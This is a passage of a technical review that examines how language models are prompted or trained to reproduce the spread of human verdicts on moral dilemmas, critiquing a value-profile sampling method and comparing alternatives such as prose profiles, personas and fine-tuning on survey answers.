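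The size of a profile is also unclear. Russo and colleagues mention the three most salient values as an example, but in their printed prompt they tell the model that it has 60 scored values. The example above reconciles the two by giving 57 values a score of 0. The model may instead have received positive scores for many more values. If those scores were the shares in Gₜ, all 32 prompts for a dilemma would be identical, and only random token sampling could make the answers differ.

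Between these extremes, the variety of the profiles depends on how many values the program draws for each one, a number Russo and colleagues don't report. With a single draw, every profile consists of one value with a weight of 1. With twelve draws, profiles differ a lot. With 1,200 draws from the invented topic above, nearly every profile would contain family, autonomy and parental responsibility, with weights close to 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. The number of draws could therefore matter as much as α, but Russo and colleagues tested only α.

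G₀ has a smaller problem. The formula in the paper is

G₀(v_k) = (1/N) Σ_i I[v_k ∈ rationale_i]

where I[…] is 1 if rationale i cites value v_k and 0 if it doesn't. This gives the share of rationales that cite a value. Because one rationale can cite several values, these shares can add up to more than 1, and G₀ is then not a probability distribution. The remedy is to divide by the total number of mentions instead of the number of rationales.

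It would be easy to forget to normalise the shares, since a Dirichlet distribution accepts any positive numbers and the program would run without an error. But the omission would change the meaning of α. If rationales cite three values on average, the unnormalised shares add up to 3, and a nominal α of 10 acts like 30. The standard deviation of autonomy's share would then be 4 percentage points instead of 7. Two teams could both report α = 10 but sample quite different topics if only one of them normalised the shares.

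The printed prompt tells the model to follow a profile but has a slot only for the dilemma, with none for the profile's scores. In the first version of the paper, Russo and colleagues write that each profile is "injected into the model prompt", so the slot was probably left out of the printed version by mistake. It is still unclear where in the prompt the scores appeared and whether values with a score of 0 were included.

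Russo and colleagues also don't name the model or models that received the profiles. They tested five settings of α with ten random repetitions each, which would take about 2.6 million calls on the full dataset. The experiments cost $1,256.53 in total, which is less than a twentieth of a cent per call even if all of it was spent on these calls. So either the model was very cheap or these repetitions used only part of the dataset.

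### Choices for someone repeating the method

**Number of values.** A sensible target is the number of values people cite in a typical rationale, counted from the extraction model's labels on the comments. Profiles with very few values produce caricatures, while dozens of small numbers make it hard to see how long profiles differ. The number could also vary between profiles, as it does among commenters.

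People who cite family may often cite loyalty as well, but DMP draws each value independently, so it will produce combinations that few people hold. Copying the set of values from a randomly chosen real comment would avoid this, though it would bring the method closer to profiling real individuals.

For short value profiles, words seem a better default than numbers. DMP's prompt explains only the two ends of its numerical scale, so the model has to infer what 0.3 means. The demographic persona prompt in the same paper explains in words what −1, 0 and +1 stand for on each of its three scales. A verbal profile might read "cares most about family, a fair amount about autonomy, and somewhat about compassion". This loses the exact ratios between the values, but in a three-value profile those ratios come from a handful of random draws and carry little information.

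The simplest version of the method drops the topics and samples every profile from the whole-population distribution G₀, which also removes α. However, the profiles would be less relevant to each dilemma. Parental responsibility is not among people's ten most common values, so its overall share is at most 2.1%, and at most 6% of profiles made from three draws would include it. It is one of the main considerations in the brother's dilemma, but at most about two of the 32 profiles would include it. Other profiles would contain values with little bearing on the refusal, such as punctuality or animal welfare.

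Sampling by topic avoids much of this, provided that the topic distributions come from real counts, but it requires a way to handle dilemmas that span several topics. DMP assigns one topic to each dilemma, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found that most dilemmas on the forum combine at least two, such as family and money. Their topic model gives each post a probability for every topic, and these probabilities could serve as mixing weights. If the brother's dilemma is 60% family and 40% money, and autonomy makes up 4% of mentions in the family topic and 12% in the money topic, autonomy's share for this dilemma is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 7.2%. Nguyen and colleagues released their data and code, which could be reused for this step.

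Anyone who keeps a Dirichlet prior can estimate α from the data by measuring how much topics really differ. Rearranging the formula for the standard deviation gives

α = m_k (1 − m_k) / SD² − 1

If autonomy's share varied across topics with a standard deviation of 3 points, α would be about 57. If it varied by 7 points, α would be about 10. Small topics vary more by chance, so the raw standard deviation needs a correction. MacKay and Peto apply this idea more thoroughly by finding the α and the average distribution that make the observed counts most probable.

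They also show why raw overall frequencies can be a poor starting point for a topic with little data. In a text full of the phrase "you see", the two words may be equally frequent, but "see" occurs almost only after "you", while "you" follows many different words. "You" is therefore the better guess after a word that hasn't occurred before. Similarly, marital respect could rank high in G₀ only because the forum attracts many quarrels between spouses, and that weight shouldn't carry over to a new topic about landlords. Counting the topics in which a value appears would give a better average than counting its mentions.

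**Strength of the instruction.** The DMP prompt instructs the model to follow only the profile. This makes the profile most likely to change the verdict, so it suits a test of whether a model can follow a profile at all. But people don't judge that way. Someone who cares most about family still notices that the narrator has children to support. A milder instruction, such as to give these values extra weight, is closer to how a person with those values would judge. It lets the other facts of the case affect the verdict, but also the model's baseline verdict.

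Saving every profile with the verdict and rationale it produced takes almost no extra effort. Researchers can calculate the verdict gap from the totals alone, but they need these records to check whether profiles that emphasize family led to different verdicts from profiles that emphasize autonomy.

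## Other ways to give a model human values

DMP gives a model a few weighted values sampled from a whole population. Other methods give it a description of one real person, a demographic label or a moral theory, or they retrain it on people's answers. These methods need different data, and not all are meant to reproduce the spread of human verdicts.

### Prose profiles of real people

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes each person with a short list of values and beliefs. It uses two language models, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder receives some of a person's past ratings, such as which comments they found hateful, and writes a list of values that might explain those ratings. The decoder receives this list with a new question and gives a probability for each answer the person might choose.

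Suppose a forum user excused someone who skipped a cousin's wedding and blamed a father who spent his children's savings. The encoder might write that the user puts children before other relatives and doesn't feel bound by what a family expects. The decoder could then predict that the user would accept the narrator's refusal to pay for a brother's degree. A DMP profile that scores family at 0.5 is much less informative for this prediction, because it doesn't show which relatives come first.

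Sorensen and colleagues trained only the decoder, a model with nine billion parameters. The encoder was an ordinary chat model with a prompt that asked for general beliefs and allowed speculation. Leaving the encoder untrained made it harder for the two models to develop a private code, in which a profile's words would predict ratings without having their usual meaning.

The researchers trained the decoder on half of the people and tested it on the other half. Even for the people in the test half, the encoder received only some of the ratings, and the decoder had to predict the rest. A profile could therefore score well only if it helped the decoder predict ratings on new questions.

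### How much a profile helps

The measure of success is usable information, which is the drop in the decoder's prediction loss when it receives the profile:

I = L(without profile) − L(with profile)

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(actual rating)

Here p is the probability the decoder gave to the answer the person chose, and n is the number of ratings in the test. If a profile raises that probability from 50% to 60%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, so the usable information is 0.18 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Sorensen and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each kind of input, including one for demographics and one for the past ratings themselves, given as examples.

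The table gives the paper's results for six datasets, using profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the three encoders tested. The last column shows the amount of usable information in the profile as a share of the amount in the examples.

| Dataset and task | Raters | Ratings | Demographics (nats) | Profile (nats) | Examples (nats) | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, US political and social opinions | 10,000 | 731,000 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
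| Hatespeech-Kumar, hate speech | 864 | 37,000 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| DICES, toxicity in chatbot conversations | 160 | 65,000 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism, moral judgments | 4,500 | 199,000 | none available | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |
| Habermas-Likert, UK political opinions | 259 | 3,100 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 52% |
| Prism, preferred chatbot replies | 1,400 | 8,000 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 220% |

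On the four large datasets, the profiles preserved over 70% of the usable information in the examples. The two small datasets seem too noisy to support a conclusion, since the figure for Prism was 220%.

The 70% figure compares profiles with examples, and the examples themselves don't make people very predictable. On the three large datasets with human raters, a profile reduced the loss by only about 11% and raised accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points, leaving most of the variation between people's answers unexplained.

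ValuePrism looks like the exception, with loss 34% lower and accuracy up from 59% to 77%. It is also the only one of the six datasets that covers moral judgments, but its raters are values, rights and duties rather than people. GPT-4 wrote the dataset for *Value Kaleidoscope*, and Sorensen and colleagues treated each entry as one rater. The encoder had to infer, for instance, that a "rater" who opposes lying and supports confessing stands for honesty. That is much easier than describing a person whose values conflict. Naming the value gave the decoder 0.358 nats, more than 32 examples did. So the experiment doesn't test whether a prose profile can predict a real person's verdicts on moral dilemmas.

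Demographics provided almost no information except on political opinion. For hate speech, 18 attributes of the rater together provided 0.003 nats of information. On OpinionQA, demographics slightly outperformed the profiles, and political ideology alone provided 0.091 nats. Demographics and profiles also complemented each other there, since together they matched the 32 examples.

A profile's usefulness depends heavily on the encoder that writes it. On DICES, profiles from two smaller encoders made the decoder's predictions worse than they were with no profile. A fluent profile can still be misleading, so prose profiles need testing on verdicts withheld from the encoder.

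There is less evidence on rationales. One dataset, Habermas-Likert, included people's written justifications. Neither profiles nor demographics significantly helped a decoder predict their wording, but this negative result is weak because there were so few ratings. Past examples did help, though perhaps only because they revealed each person's writing style.

### Matching profiles to predictions

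Sorensen and colleagues also checked whether the decoder uses profiles in a way that makes sense, which better predictions don't guarantee. They ran the decoder on each question with 100 profiles and picked the two that produced the most different predictions. They then gave Gemini both profiles and both predictions and asked it to match each profile to its prediction. Gemini was right in 80 to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing.

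One question was whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral, immoral or dependent on context. The decoder gave "moral" a probability of 92% with a profile built on individual liberty and autonomy, and "immoral" a probability of 94% with a profile that put the collective good above individual needs.

This is evidence against rationalisation in that system, since the profile almost completely reversed the prediction and the decoder wrote no reasons. But the test used the two most different of 100 profiles, which is the easiest case, and the judge was a model from the same family as the encoder. The test also checks only the direction of the change. A decoder that exaggerated every value would pass, because Gemini could still match the profiles correctly.

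The trained decoder's probabilities were well calibrated, so answers it rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time. Without training on the task, both accuracy and calibration were worse. Chat models usually picked the right answer more often than raw pretrained models, but they had a higher loss on four of the six datasets because their probabilities were less reliable. DMP relies on prompting alone, so a chat model's overconfidence could carry over into its verdicts.

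### From individuals to a group

A set of individual profiles can also represent a population. Sorensen and colleagues used 100 profiles to estimate how likely two raters were to agree on an item, and compared these estimates with how often real raters agreed. The correlation was positive in all three datasets that allowed the test and statistically significant in two, but the estimates explained less than a fifth of the variation in real agreement (R² below 0.2).

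Part of the problem was that the human data had only about five raters per item. On a yes-or-no question, the share of agreeing pairs among five people can only be 40, 60 or 100%, so even a perfect forecast would look inaccurate. Still, individual profiles did worst at predicting where people disagree, which is the task closest to what DMP attempts.

The researchers also tried sharing a few profiles among many people. An algorithm chose two, four or eight profiles from 100 candidates to minimize the loss when each person received the one that fit them best. On toxicity, two shared profiles preserved 60% of the usable information and eight preserved 93%, compared with 71% for individual profiles. Eight were also enough for political opinion, but on hate speech they preserved only 46%.

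Where people fall into a few camps, DMP's random draws could be replaced with one complete profile per camp, used in proportion to the camp's size. It is unclear whether people divide this way over everyday dilemmas. The toxicity camps differed mainly in how easily people took offence, which is hardly a difference in values. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) found a similar difference among people who labelled the moral content of texts, some of whom applied moral labels freely and others only cautiously. A profile inferred from ratings can record this kind of strictness, but DMP's profiles can't, because a harsh commenter and a lenient one may cite the same values.

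### What independent draws lose

The main difference between DMP's profiles and those of real people is that DMP draws each value separately from population frequencies. Its profiles therefore don't capture which values occur together in a person, as a real person's profile does. They also don't capture how those values led to verdicts, which a real person's profile reflects if it comes from that person's ratings.

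Suppose a forum has two equal camps. One cites family and loyalty and condemns the narrator's refusal to pay, while the other cites autonomy and self-reliance and accepts it. Each value makes up a quarter of all mentions. A program that draws two values independently will take one from each camp half the time, so half of its profiles will match no one in the forum. If the model falls back on a baseline verdict of "acceptable" for those mixed profiles, it will accept the refusal in 75% of its answers, although only 50% of people do. Sampling each person's values together would avoid this error.

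Even when a profile combines values realistically, it matters how those values relate to verdicts. Concern for the narrator's children can count for or against the refusal, but a count of mentions adds both kinds together. An encoder given a person's verdicts on similar cases could describe which way that concern usually sways them. Prose can also express such trade-offs. For example, one of the toxicity profiles includes the line "Focus on intent rather than impact".

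Sorensen and colleagues needed at least four ratings from each person, whereas DMP can work with a single comment. That requirement may be easier to meet than it seems, because forum users comment on many threads. Russo and colleagues already used commenters' histories to infer demographics, and they could have taken past verdicts from the same histories.

Privacy is the harder problem, because people may not want anyone to infer their values from their old comments. The inferred values may also be wrong, since several sets of values could explain the same few verdicts. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people could write their own profiles or correct the inferred ones, which is practical only because the profiles are in plain language.

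### Profiles from questionnaires and writing

Asking people about their values in a questionnaire avoids having to guess them from behaviour. For *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) gave 959 Americans a 57-item questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values. The researchers used real profiles rather than synthetic ones to get combinations of values that people actually hold. For testing, they picked 152 profiles that differed as much as possible.

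Their most useful idea for DMP is a filter that chooses values for each question. A language model rates the relevance r of every value to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The program multiplies this by u, the value's importance to the user relative to that user's own average:

s = u × r

It puts the two highest-scoring values into the prompt and can also list relevant values that matter little to the user. For example, a user might score hedonism at +1.0, caring for close others at +0.8, independence of action at +0.5 and achievement at −0.6. For the brother's dilemma, the relevance ratings of these values might be 0, 1, 1 and 0.5. The prompt would list caring and independence as priorities and achievement as a low priority. Hedonism is the user's strongest value, but the prompt would omit it because it has no bearing on tuition fees.

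Prompts with only the relevant values worked better than prompts with the full profile or the user's demographics. Combining this filter with extra training for each value worked best. DMP could filter the profile for each dilemma in the same way, which would remove values such as punctuality when the dilemma is about family money.

However, these scores reflect only how closely the values expressed in the advice match the user's profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh write that their "goal is not to predict user choices", and a model could score well by changing only its reasons and keeping the same recommendation. The questionnaire keeps each person's values together but contains no verdicts, so it preserves only one of the two connections that DMP loses.

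Profiles can also come from what people write. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) built value profiles for demographic groups and used them to predict the groups' survey answers. For religious groups, the profiles raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 44.5% to 57.4%. A description of a group's values can therefore be more useful than its name alone, though it still treats everyone in the group alike.

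Kim and colleagues also asked several models for numerical scores of how strongly a text supported or opposed a value. In 48% of cases, the models disagreed even about whether the text supported or opposed it. When asked instead which of two texts expressed the value more strongly, they disagreed in 29% of cases. Comparisons are therefore probably better than direct scores for extracting weighted profiles from comments.

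### Annotator profiles without a trained decoder

Prose profiles look much less impressive without a trained decoder. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) had models imitate individual annotators, the people who label data for research. Each annotator had judged pairs of sentences and explained every judgment. The table gives results for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two tasks: deciding whether the first sentence implies or contradicts the second, and scoring how closely two sentences match in meaning.

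| What the model received | Correct label, implication task | Exact score, similarity task |
|---|---|---|
| Only an annotator's ID | 47% | 29% |
| Profile based on 50 past judgments | 49% | 28% |
| The 50 judgments themselves | 54% | 41% |
| Both profile and judgments | 55% | 42% |
| Separate training for each annotator | 64% | 45% |

The profile alone made almost no difference. The gap between prompting and training was smaller in larger models, so the weakness may be partly due to model size. The study had only four annotators per task, and neither task involved moral judgment. Still, the result suggests that DMP may have the same weakness, because it also relies on a model with no extra training to turn a short profile into a judgment.

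The paper also tested whether a classifier could identify which of the four annotators had written an explanation. After the researchers reduced the influence of the sentences themselves, the classifier was right only 57% of the time when given a single explanation, compared with 25% for guessing. Given groups of 50 explanations from the same annotator, it was right 96% of the time. A single explanation is therefore weak evidence of whose outlook it expresses, and comparisons need many explanations from each person or profile.

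Chen and colleagues then trained the models further to prefer an annotator's own explanation over another annotator's explanation for a similar judgment. On the implication task, this made Qwen3's output easier to attribute to the right annotator but its labels slightly less accurate (63% instead of 64%), so a model can get better at imitating someone's reasons without getting better at predicting their decisions.

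### Personas, moral foundations and panels

A demographic persona gives the model facts about who someone is instead of a set of values. Russo and colleagues tried two versions. For the explicit one, they estimated the distribution of ages and genders from what commenters had disclosed, then drew a new age and gender for each prompt. For example, they might ask the model to answer as a 34-year-old female Reddit user who discusses moral dilemmas.

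Few commenters disclose their age or gender, so the other version inferred a persona from where people post. Earlier research had given Reddit communities scores from −1 to +1 for age, gender and political leaning. A user's score is the average over their communities, weighted by number of comments:

score = Σ (comments in community × community's score) / Σ comments

Someone who wrote 30 comments in a community with an age score of +0.6 and 10 in a community with an age score of −0.2 gets an age score of (30 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.2) / 40 = 0.4. The prompt then gives the model all three scores.

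The gender scale may contain a mistake. Russo and colleagues describe it as running from feminine to masculine, but their prompt defines −1 as male and +1 as female. If −1 meant feminine in the original scores and nobody converted them, every inferred persona had the wrong gender.

Both versions leave the model to guess which values go with an age, a gender or a political leaning, which invites stereotypes. Sorensen and colleagues got weak results for demographics in their experiment, which suggests that these traits have little connection to people's values outside political questions. Personas also erase differences within a group, since two 34-year-old women get the same prompt even if their values differ.

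Profiles over the six moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty) describe values, but very broadly. Russo and colleagues built them in two ways. In one, GPT-4 assigned each of the 60 values to a foundation, so the human frequencies carried over to the foundations. In the other, they applied a dictionary to the rationales for each dilemma. The dictionary gives each of more than 3,000 words a probability of reflecting each foundation. The sampling then worked as in DMP.

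The foundations have decades of psychological research behind them, and using six categories takes far less data than using 60. But they are too coarse for a case like the brother's, where concern for the narrator's children and concern for the brother both count as care. A profile dominated by care therefore doesn't favour either verdict.

A panel of models uses no human values. Russo and colleagues pooled verdicts from their models, choosing one at random whenever they needed more answers than there were models. This is easy to set up and requires no personal data. However, the mix of verdicts depends on which models are available, different companies' models often agree, and the panel's disagreements need not match those among people. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) describes a variant that assigns a separate model to each community and weights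 the models by population share. This variant assumes that each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

### Prompts built on ethical theories

In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) gave models a framework for thinking about a moral question. They combined four value systems, including Schwartz's, with eight ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, which centres on empathy and duties within relationships. They also tried six general reasoning strategies, such as considering everyone affected or arguing from first principles.

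The researchers first compared all 32 combinations on two models. Schwartz's values with care ethics had the highest average accuracy, at 62.7%, but the moral foundations with duty-based ethics reached 62.3%. Both averages had standard deviations of six to seven points, so the order means little.

They then tested the winner on 12 open models and four moral datasets, with these average gains over prompts that asked only for a verdict:

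| Prompt | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Reason first, with no framework | 3.6 |
| Schwartz's values and care ethics | 3.7 |
| Reason from first principles | 7.3 |

Together, the values and the theory added only 0.1 points to the gain from having the models reason before answering. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that value-based prompts help, but judging by their figures, nearly all of the gain seems to have come from the reasoning.

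The aim also differs from DMP's. This study scored each answer against a single correct label, so a model that always gave the same verdict on a given question could still get a perfect score. Researchers could rotate the theories to vary the answers, but the mix would be arbitrary unless they knew how many people reason like a utilitarian or a care ethicist.

### Training on people's answers

The most direct way to reproduce a spread of answers is to train a model on it. Jo did this with a small Llama model (one billion parameters) and OpinionQA's survey questions. For each question, training minimises the cross-entropy

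−Σ_y P(y) ln Q(y)

where P(y) is the share of people who chose answer y and Q(y) is the model's probability for it. The loss is lowest when the two are equal. If 56% of people accept the brother's refusal and the model gives "acceptable" a probability of 94%, the loss is about 1.27. At 56%, it would be 0.69. The model is penalised for its confidence even though it favours the majority's verdict.

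Jo measured success by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move between answers, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. On a question with two answers one step apart, it equals the verdict gap. Training reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions that the model hadn't seen. Choosing one better temperature for all questions reduced it to 0.17 without changing the model, so making the model less confident was enough to achieve more than half of the gain.

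Training on one subject improved the answers on almost all others, with the largest gains between related subjects, such as from politics to trust in institutions. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports larger improvements with more data and models of up to 70 billion parameters. The distances between its models' answers and people's were 32 to 46% lower than the best alternative's on new topics, and 39 to 42% lower on a different family of surveys. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), trained models also did better than prompted ones, but they did worse on new questions than on new countries. That is a concern for moral advice because nearly every dilemma is a new question.

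After training on the surveys, Jo's model also did worse on a test of general knowledge. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* did better on that test, but it cut short about a third of its stories and told jokes without punchlines. These side effects were hard to predict, though larger models may be more robust.

A model trained this way can match how many people hold each view without representing who holds it or why. It produces no profile to inspect and no human-like rationale. Researchers can instead control the viewpoint by training a model to judge from whichever value the prompt names. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) did this with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. A seven-billion-parameter model reached 81.3% accuracy on the *Value Kaleidoscope* data. With only a prompt, GPT-4.1 did about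 as well on a measure that weights each answer category equally, so a strong model may not need the training.

### Which method suits which aim

| Aim | Most suitable method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a population's spread of answers | Training on answer distributions | Many people's answers to each question, and access to the model's parameters | Gives no reasons and can damage other abilities |
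| Predict one person's verdicts | Past verdicts as examples, with a trained decoder | Several verdicts from that person | Most variation remains unexplained |
| Let people inspect and correct how a model represents them | Prose value profile | Past verdicts or an interview | Loses some information and depends on a good encoder |
| Give advice that reflects a user's priorities | Questionnaire profile, filtered by relevance | A completed questionnaire | May change only the reasons given |
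| Widen the range of values without tracking individuals | DMP | One set of comments from the population | Breaks the links between values, and between values and verdicts |
| Represent groups on political questions | Demographic personas, preferably with value profiles | Demographic data | Encourages stereotypes |
| Compare results with research in moral psychology | Moral-foundation profiles | Rationales and a word list or mapping | Too coarse for many everyday dilemmas |
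| Get some variety without human data | Panel of models | Access to several models | Its disagreements aren't those of people |
| Improve accuracy where there is an accepted answer | Prompts that ask for structured reasoning | Only a prompt | Doesn't aim to represent disagreement |

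## What the published results show and what they cannot tell apart

Russo and colleagues report that DMP brought a language model's verdicts and reasons much closer to people's. Their results make it very unlikely that the profiles changed only the reasons. But the verdicts may have moved because the profiles made the answers more varied, whatever values the profiles contained.

### The main results

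The table compares DMP with results obtained without profiles. For verdicts, it compares DMP with the panel of models, which had the smallest gap of the earlier methods.

| Measure | Without profiles | With DMP | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average verdict gap, all 1,618 dilemmas | 22 points | 8 points | – |
| Verdict gap where people split most evenly | 31 points | 5 points | – |
| Share of value mentions that go to the top ten values | 81.6% | 51.3% | 35.2% |
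| Value diversity (normalised entropy) | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Average verdict gap, 300 new dilemmas | 24 points | 11 points | – |
| Value diversity, 300 new dilemmas | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The paper's abstract gives the fall from 22 to 8 points as a 64.3% improvement, presumably calculated before rounding. The rise in entropy is roughly equivalent to two more equally common values per dilemma, which closes about half the gap between the models and people. The models also mentioned values outside people's top 30 more often, having almost never mentioned them before.

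The 300 new dilemmas come from the same forum but were not used to build the list of 60 values. The verdict gap fell almost as much on them as on the main dataset, but value diversity rose only half as much. Neither version of the moral-foundation profiles improved on the earlier methods.

The size of the effect is uncertain because Russo and colleagues don't name the model that received the profiles. The panel combines many models, so the drop from 22 to 8 points doesn't compare one model with and without profiles. The profiles lowered the gap by 17 points if DMP ran on GPT-4o-mini, whose own gap was 25, and by 23 if it ran on Llama 3 70B.

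### Why a smaller gap counts against rationalisation

DMP's profiles contain no verdicts, so a model that used them only as a source of reasons would write more varied rationales, but its verdict gap would not change.

In the earlier example, 18 of 32 people and 30 of 32 model answers accepted the refusal to pay for a brother's degree, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. If the profiles affected only the reasons, about 30 of the answers would still accept the refusal, and the gap would stay about the same. The published gap fell substantially, so many verdicts must have changed.

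Three other results support the paper's conclusion. The gap shrank on dilemmas that weren't used to build the value list. Profiles over six foundations, sampled the same way, didn't help, so giving the model just any varying profile isn't enough. The gap also shrank outside the most divided dilemmas. The five consensus bands are almost equal in size, so the averages in the table imply that the gap in the other four fell from about 20 points to about 9. A model that had started answering at random would have had a gap of about 30 points there.

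This is good evidence against the extreme version of the worry, in which every verdict stays the same, but much weaker evidence against a milder version, in which many do. To reduce the gap from 22 points to 8, a model has to change at least 14 answers in every 100. The other 86 could all be its original verdicts with reasons borrowed from the profiles. In the brother's case, DMP might reduce the number of acceptances from 30 to 20, which would leave a gap of 6 points. Ten verdicts would have changed, but the other 22 might be rationalisations.

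### More varied reasons were almost guaranteed

The value figures add little to this case, because the prompt supplied the values. DMP prompts the model to judge by its profile and then explain the judgment, so a cooperative model will mention what the profile contains even if the profile had no influence on the verdict.

A rough calculation shows how far copying could go. If the rationales named exactly the values in the profiles, and the profiles followed people's overall frequencies, the top ten values would make up about 35% of mentions. Without profiles they made up 81.6%. A mixture of about two-thirds copied values and one-third the model's usual ones gives the published 51.3%:

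0.65 × 35.2 + 0.35 × 81.6 ≈ 51.4

The real profiles kept only the most frequent values in each draw, so they may have been more concentrated than this, and the copied share would then have to be higher. Either way, copying could produce the whole rise in value diversity. The rise shows that the model followed the instruction when it wrote its reasons, but a rationalising model would do the same.

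### How randomness closes the gap

The verdict gap is harder to explain away, but more varied answers alone could narrow it. Without profiles, models tend to repeat one verdict where people disagree, so anything that makes their answers less uniform will bring them closer to people's, whether or not it involves values.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed this with opinion surveys in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of 100 people, such as their age, income and party, and had it answer 100 survey questions as each person. When they repeated a sample of these prompts 50 times each, 57% of the combinations of person and question produced the same answer every time. The average distance from real survey results was 0.46, measured by total variation, which equals the verdict gap when a question has only two answers.

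They then kept the descriptions the same but varied the order of the answer options, the wording of the question and the position of the description in the prompt. The distance fell to 0.36, with the largest drops on the questions where the answers had become most varied. Changes to spaces and punctuation barely affected the variety of the answers and didn't reduce the distance. A higher temperature reduced it by a similar amount for each unit of added entropy. Jang and colleagues write that, against a collapsed baseline, "almost any added spread lowers" the distance.

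Temperature had the same effect in the DMP study, and not only on GPT-4o-mini. When Russo and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, the gap shrank by 3 to 12 points for all 13 of their baselines. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) also reports a better match to human survey answers at higher temperatures, but also more invalid responses.

The table shows how randomness alone could affect the verdict gap. It gives the expected gap, in points, for four imaginary models that answer each dilemma 32 times. The first always gives the majority's verdict. The second tosses a coin for half of its answers and gives the majority's verdict for the rest. The third tosses a coin every time. The fourth answers "acceptable" with a probability equal to the share of people who gave that answer.

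| Consensus level | Always the majority verdict | Half coin tosses | All coin tosses | Exact human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 45 | 20 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 35 | 11 | 15 | 7 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 25 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 15 | 11 | 35 | 5 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 5 | 20 | 45 | 3 |
| Average | 25 | 14 | 26 | 6 |

Replacing half the answers with coin tosses, which use no information about values, cuts the average gap from 25 points to 14, about two-thirds of the way to DMP's 8. In the band where people are most divided, tossing a coin for every answer does almost as well as a model given the exact human rate. DMP's most striking result, the fall from 31 to 5 points, comes from this band, where a small gap is least informative.

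### Other ways to move verdicts without values

A profile prompt might also make the model stricter or more lenient overall. Models that settle on one verdict usually choose "acceptable", so any prompt that makes them stricter will narrow the gap on many divided dilemmas, whatever values it lists.

When Jang and colleagues changed the wording and order of their prompts, the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans matched real differences more closely, and the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68. The model apparently had some information about how groups differ that didn't show in its fixed answers, and irrelevant changes to the prompt brought out part of it. DMP's profiles might work in the same way, by moving the model away from its usual verdict so that its answers reflect information it already had about how people disagree.

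That knowledge can be considerable. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly to estimate the distribution of survey answers, the distance to the real results was 0.22, less than half the distance for simulated individuals. The same question would be a useful baseline for DMP. If a model can estimate in one call that 56% of people would accept the brother's refusal, making 32 calls with value profiles needs another justification, such as the individual rationales they produce.

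These explanations can all be partly true at once, and none of them requires the values to guide the verdict. Control profiles with shuffled or random values would help distinguish the explanations.

### Dilemmas on which people agree

Dilemmas with a clear majority are a better test because random verdicts don't match the human split there. If 95% of people condemn an act, a model that condemns it half the time is off by 45 points. Profiles that convey how people judge should produce more disagreement about the brother's tuition fees and very little about an obvious betrayal.

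The same trade-off appears across different kinds of model. *SimBench* (2025) compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with models further trained to follow instructions. Base models matched people better on questions where people disagreed, and instruction-tuned models did better where people agreed. Neither kind was prompted with any values for this comparison, so a good match on divided questions doesn't by itself show that a model understands human views better.

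For DMP, the text of the paper gives a separate figure only for the most divided band. The gap averages about 9 points across the other four bands, which is encouraging because the model that tossed a coin half the time would average 12 there. But the gap in the 0.9–1.0 band, which contains the clearest cases, could be as large as 17 points if the gaps in the three middle bands were as small as 32 answers per dilemma allow. Always siding with the majority would give a gap of 5 in that band. The stated figures are therefore compatible with DMP having made the model either worse or better on the clearest cases.

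Even a good result there would leave some doubt, because randomness can take forms other than coin tosses, such as lower confidence. Suppose a model condemns one act with a probability of 99% and another with a probability of 90%, while 95% of people condemn the first and 60% condemn the second. Doubling the temperature lowers the model's probabilities to 91% and 75%. The gap between the model and people stays at about 4 points on the first act and falls from 30 to 15 on the second. Lowering the model's confidence in this way improves the match with people on divided dilemmas and barely affects it on clear ones.

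This only works if the model is already less sure about the dilemmas that divide people. If it is equally confident about everything, raising the temperature will vary its verdicts just as much on dilemmas where people agree as on those where they don't. So a small gap in every band would show that information about human disagreement had reached the verdicts, but it could have come from either the profile or the model's own probabilities.

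### A gap too small to be possible

Even a perfect model would miss by some amount, so part of the 5-point gap in the most divided band may be noise. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, subtract this noise floor from the distances they measure.

For a proportion p and n independent answers, the expected miss is approximately

0.8 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.5 and n = 32, this comes to 7 points. The figure is the same however the model reaches its verdicts, as long as each call uses an independently drawn profile. A model that tossed a fair coin would miss the human shares across the band by slightly more than 8 points, since those shares are not all exactly 50%. The published gap is 5 points, below both figures.

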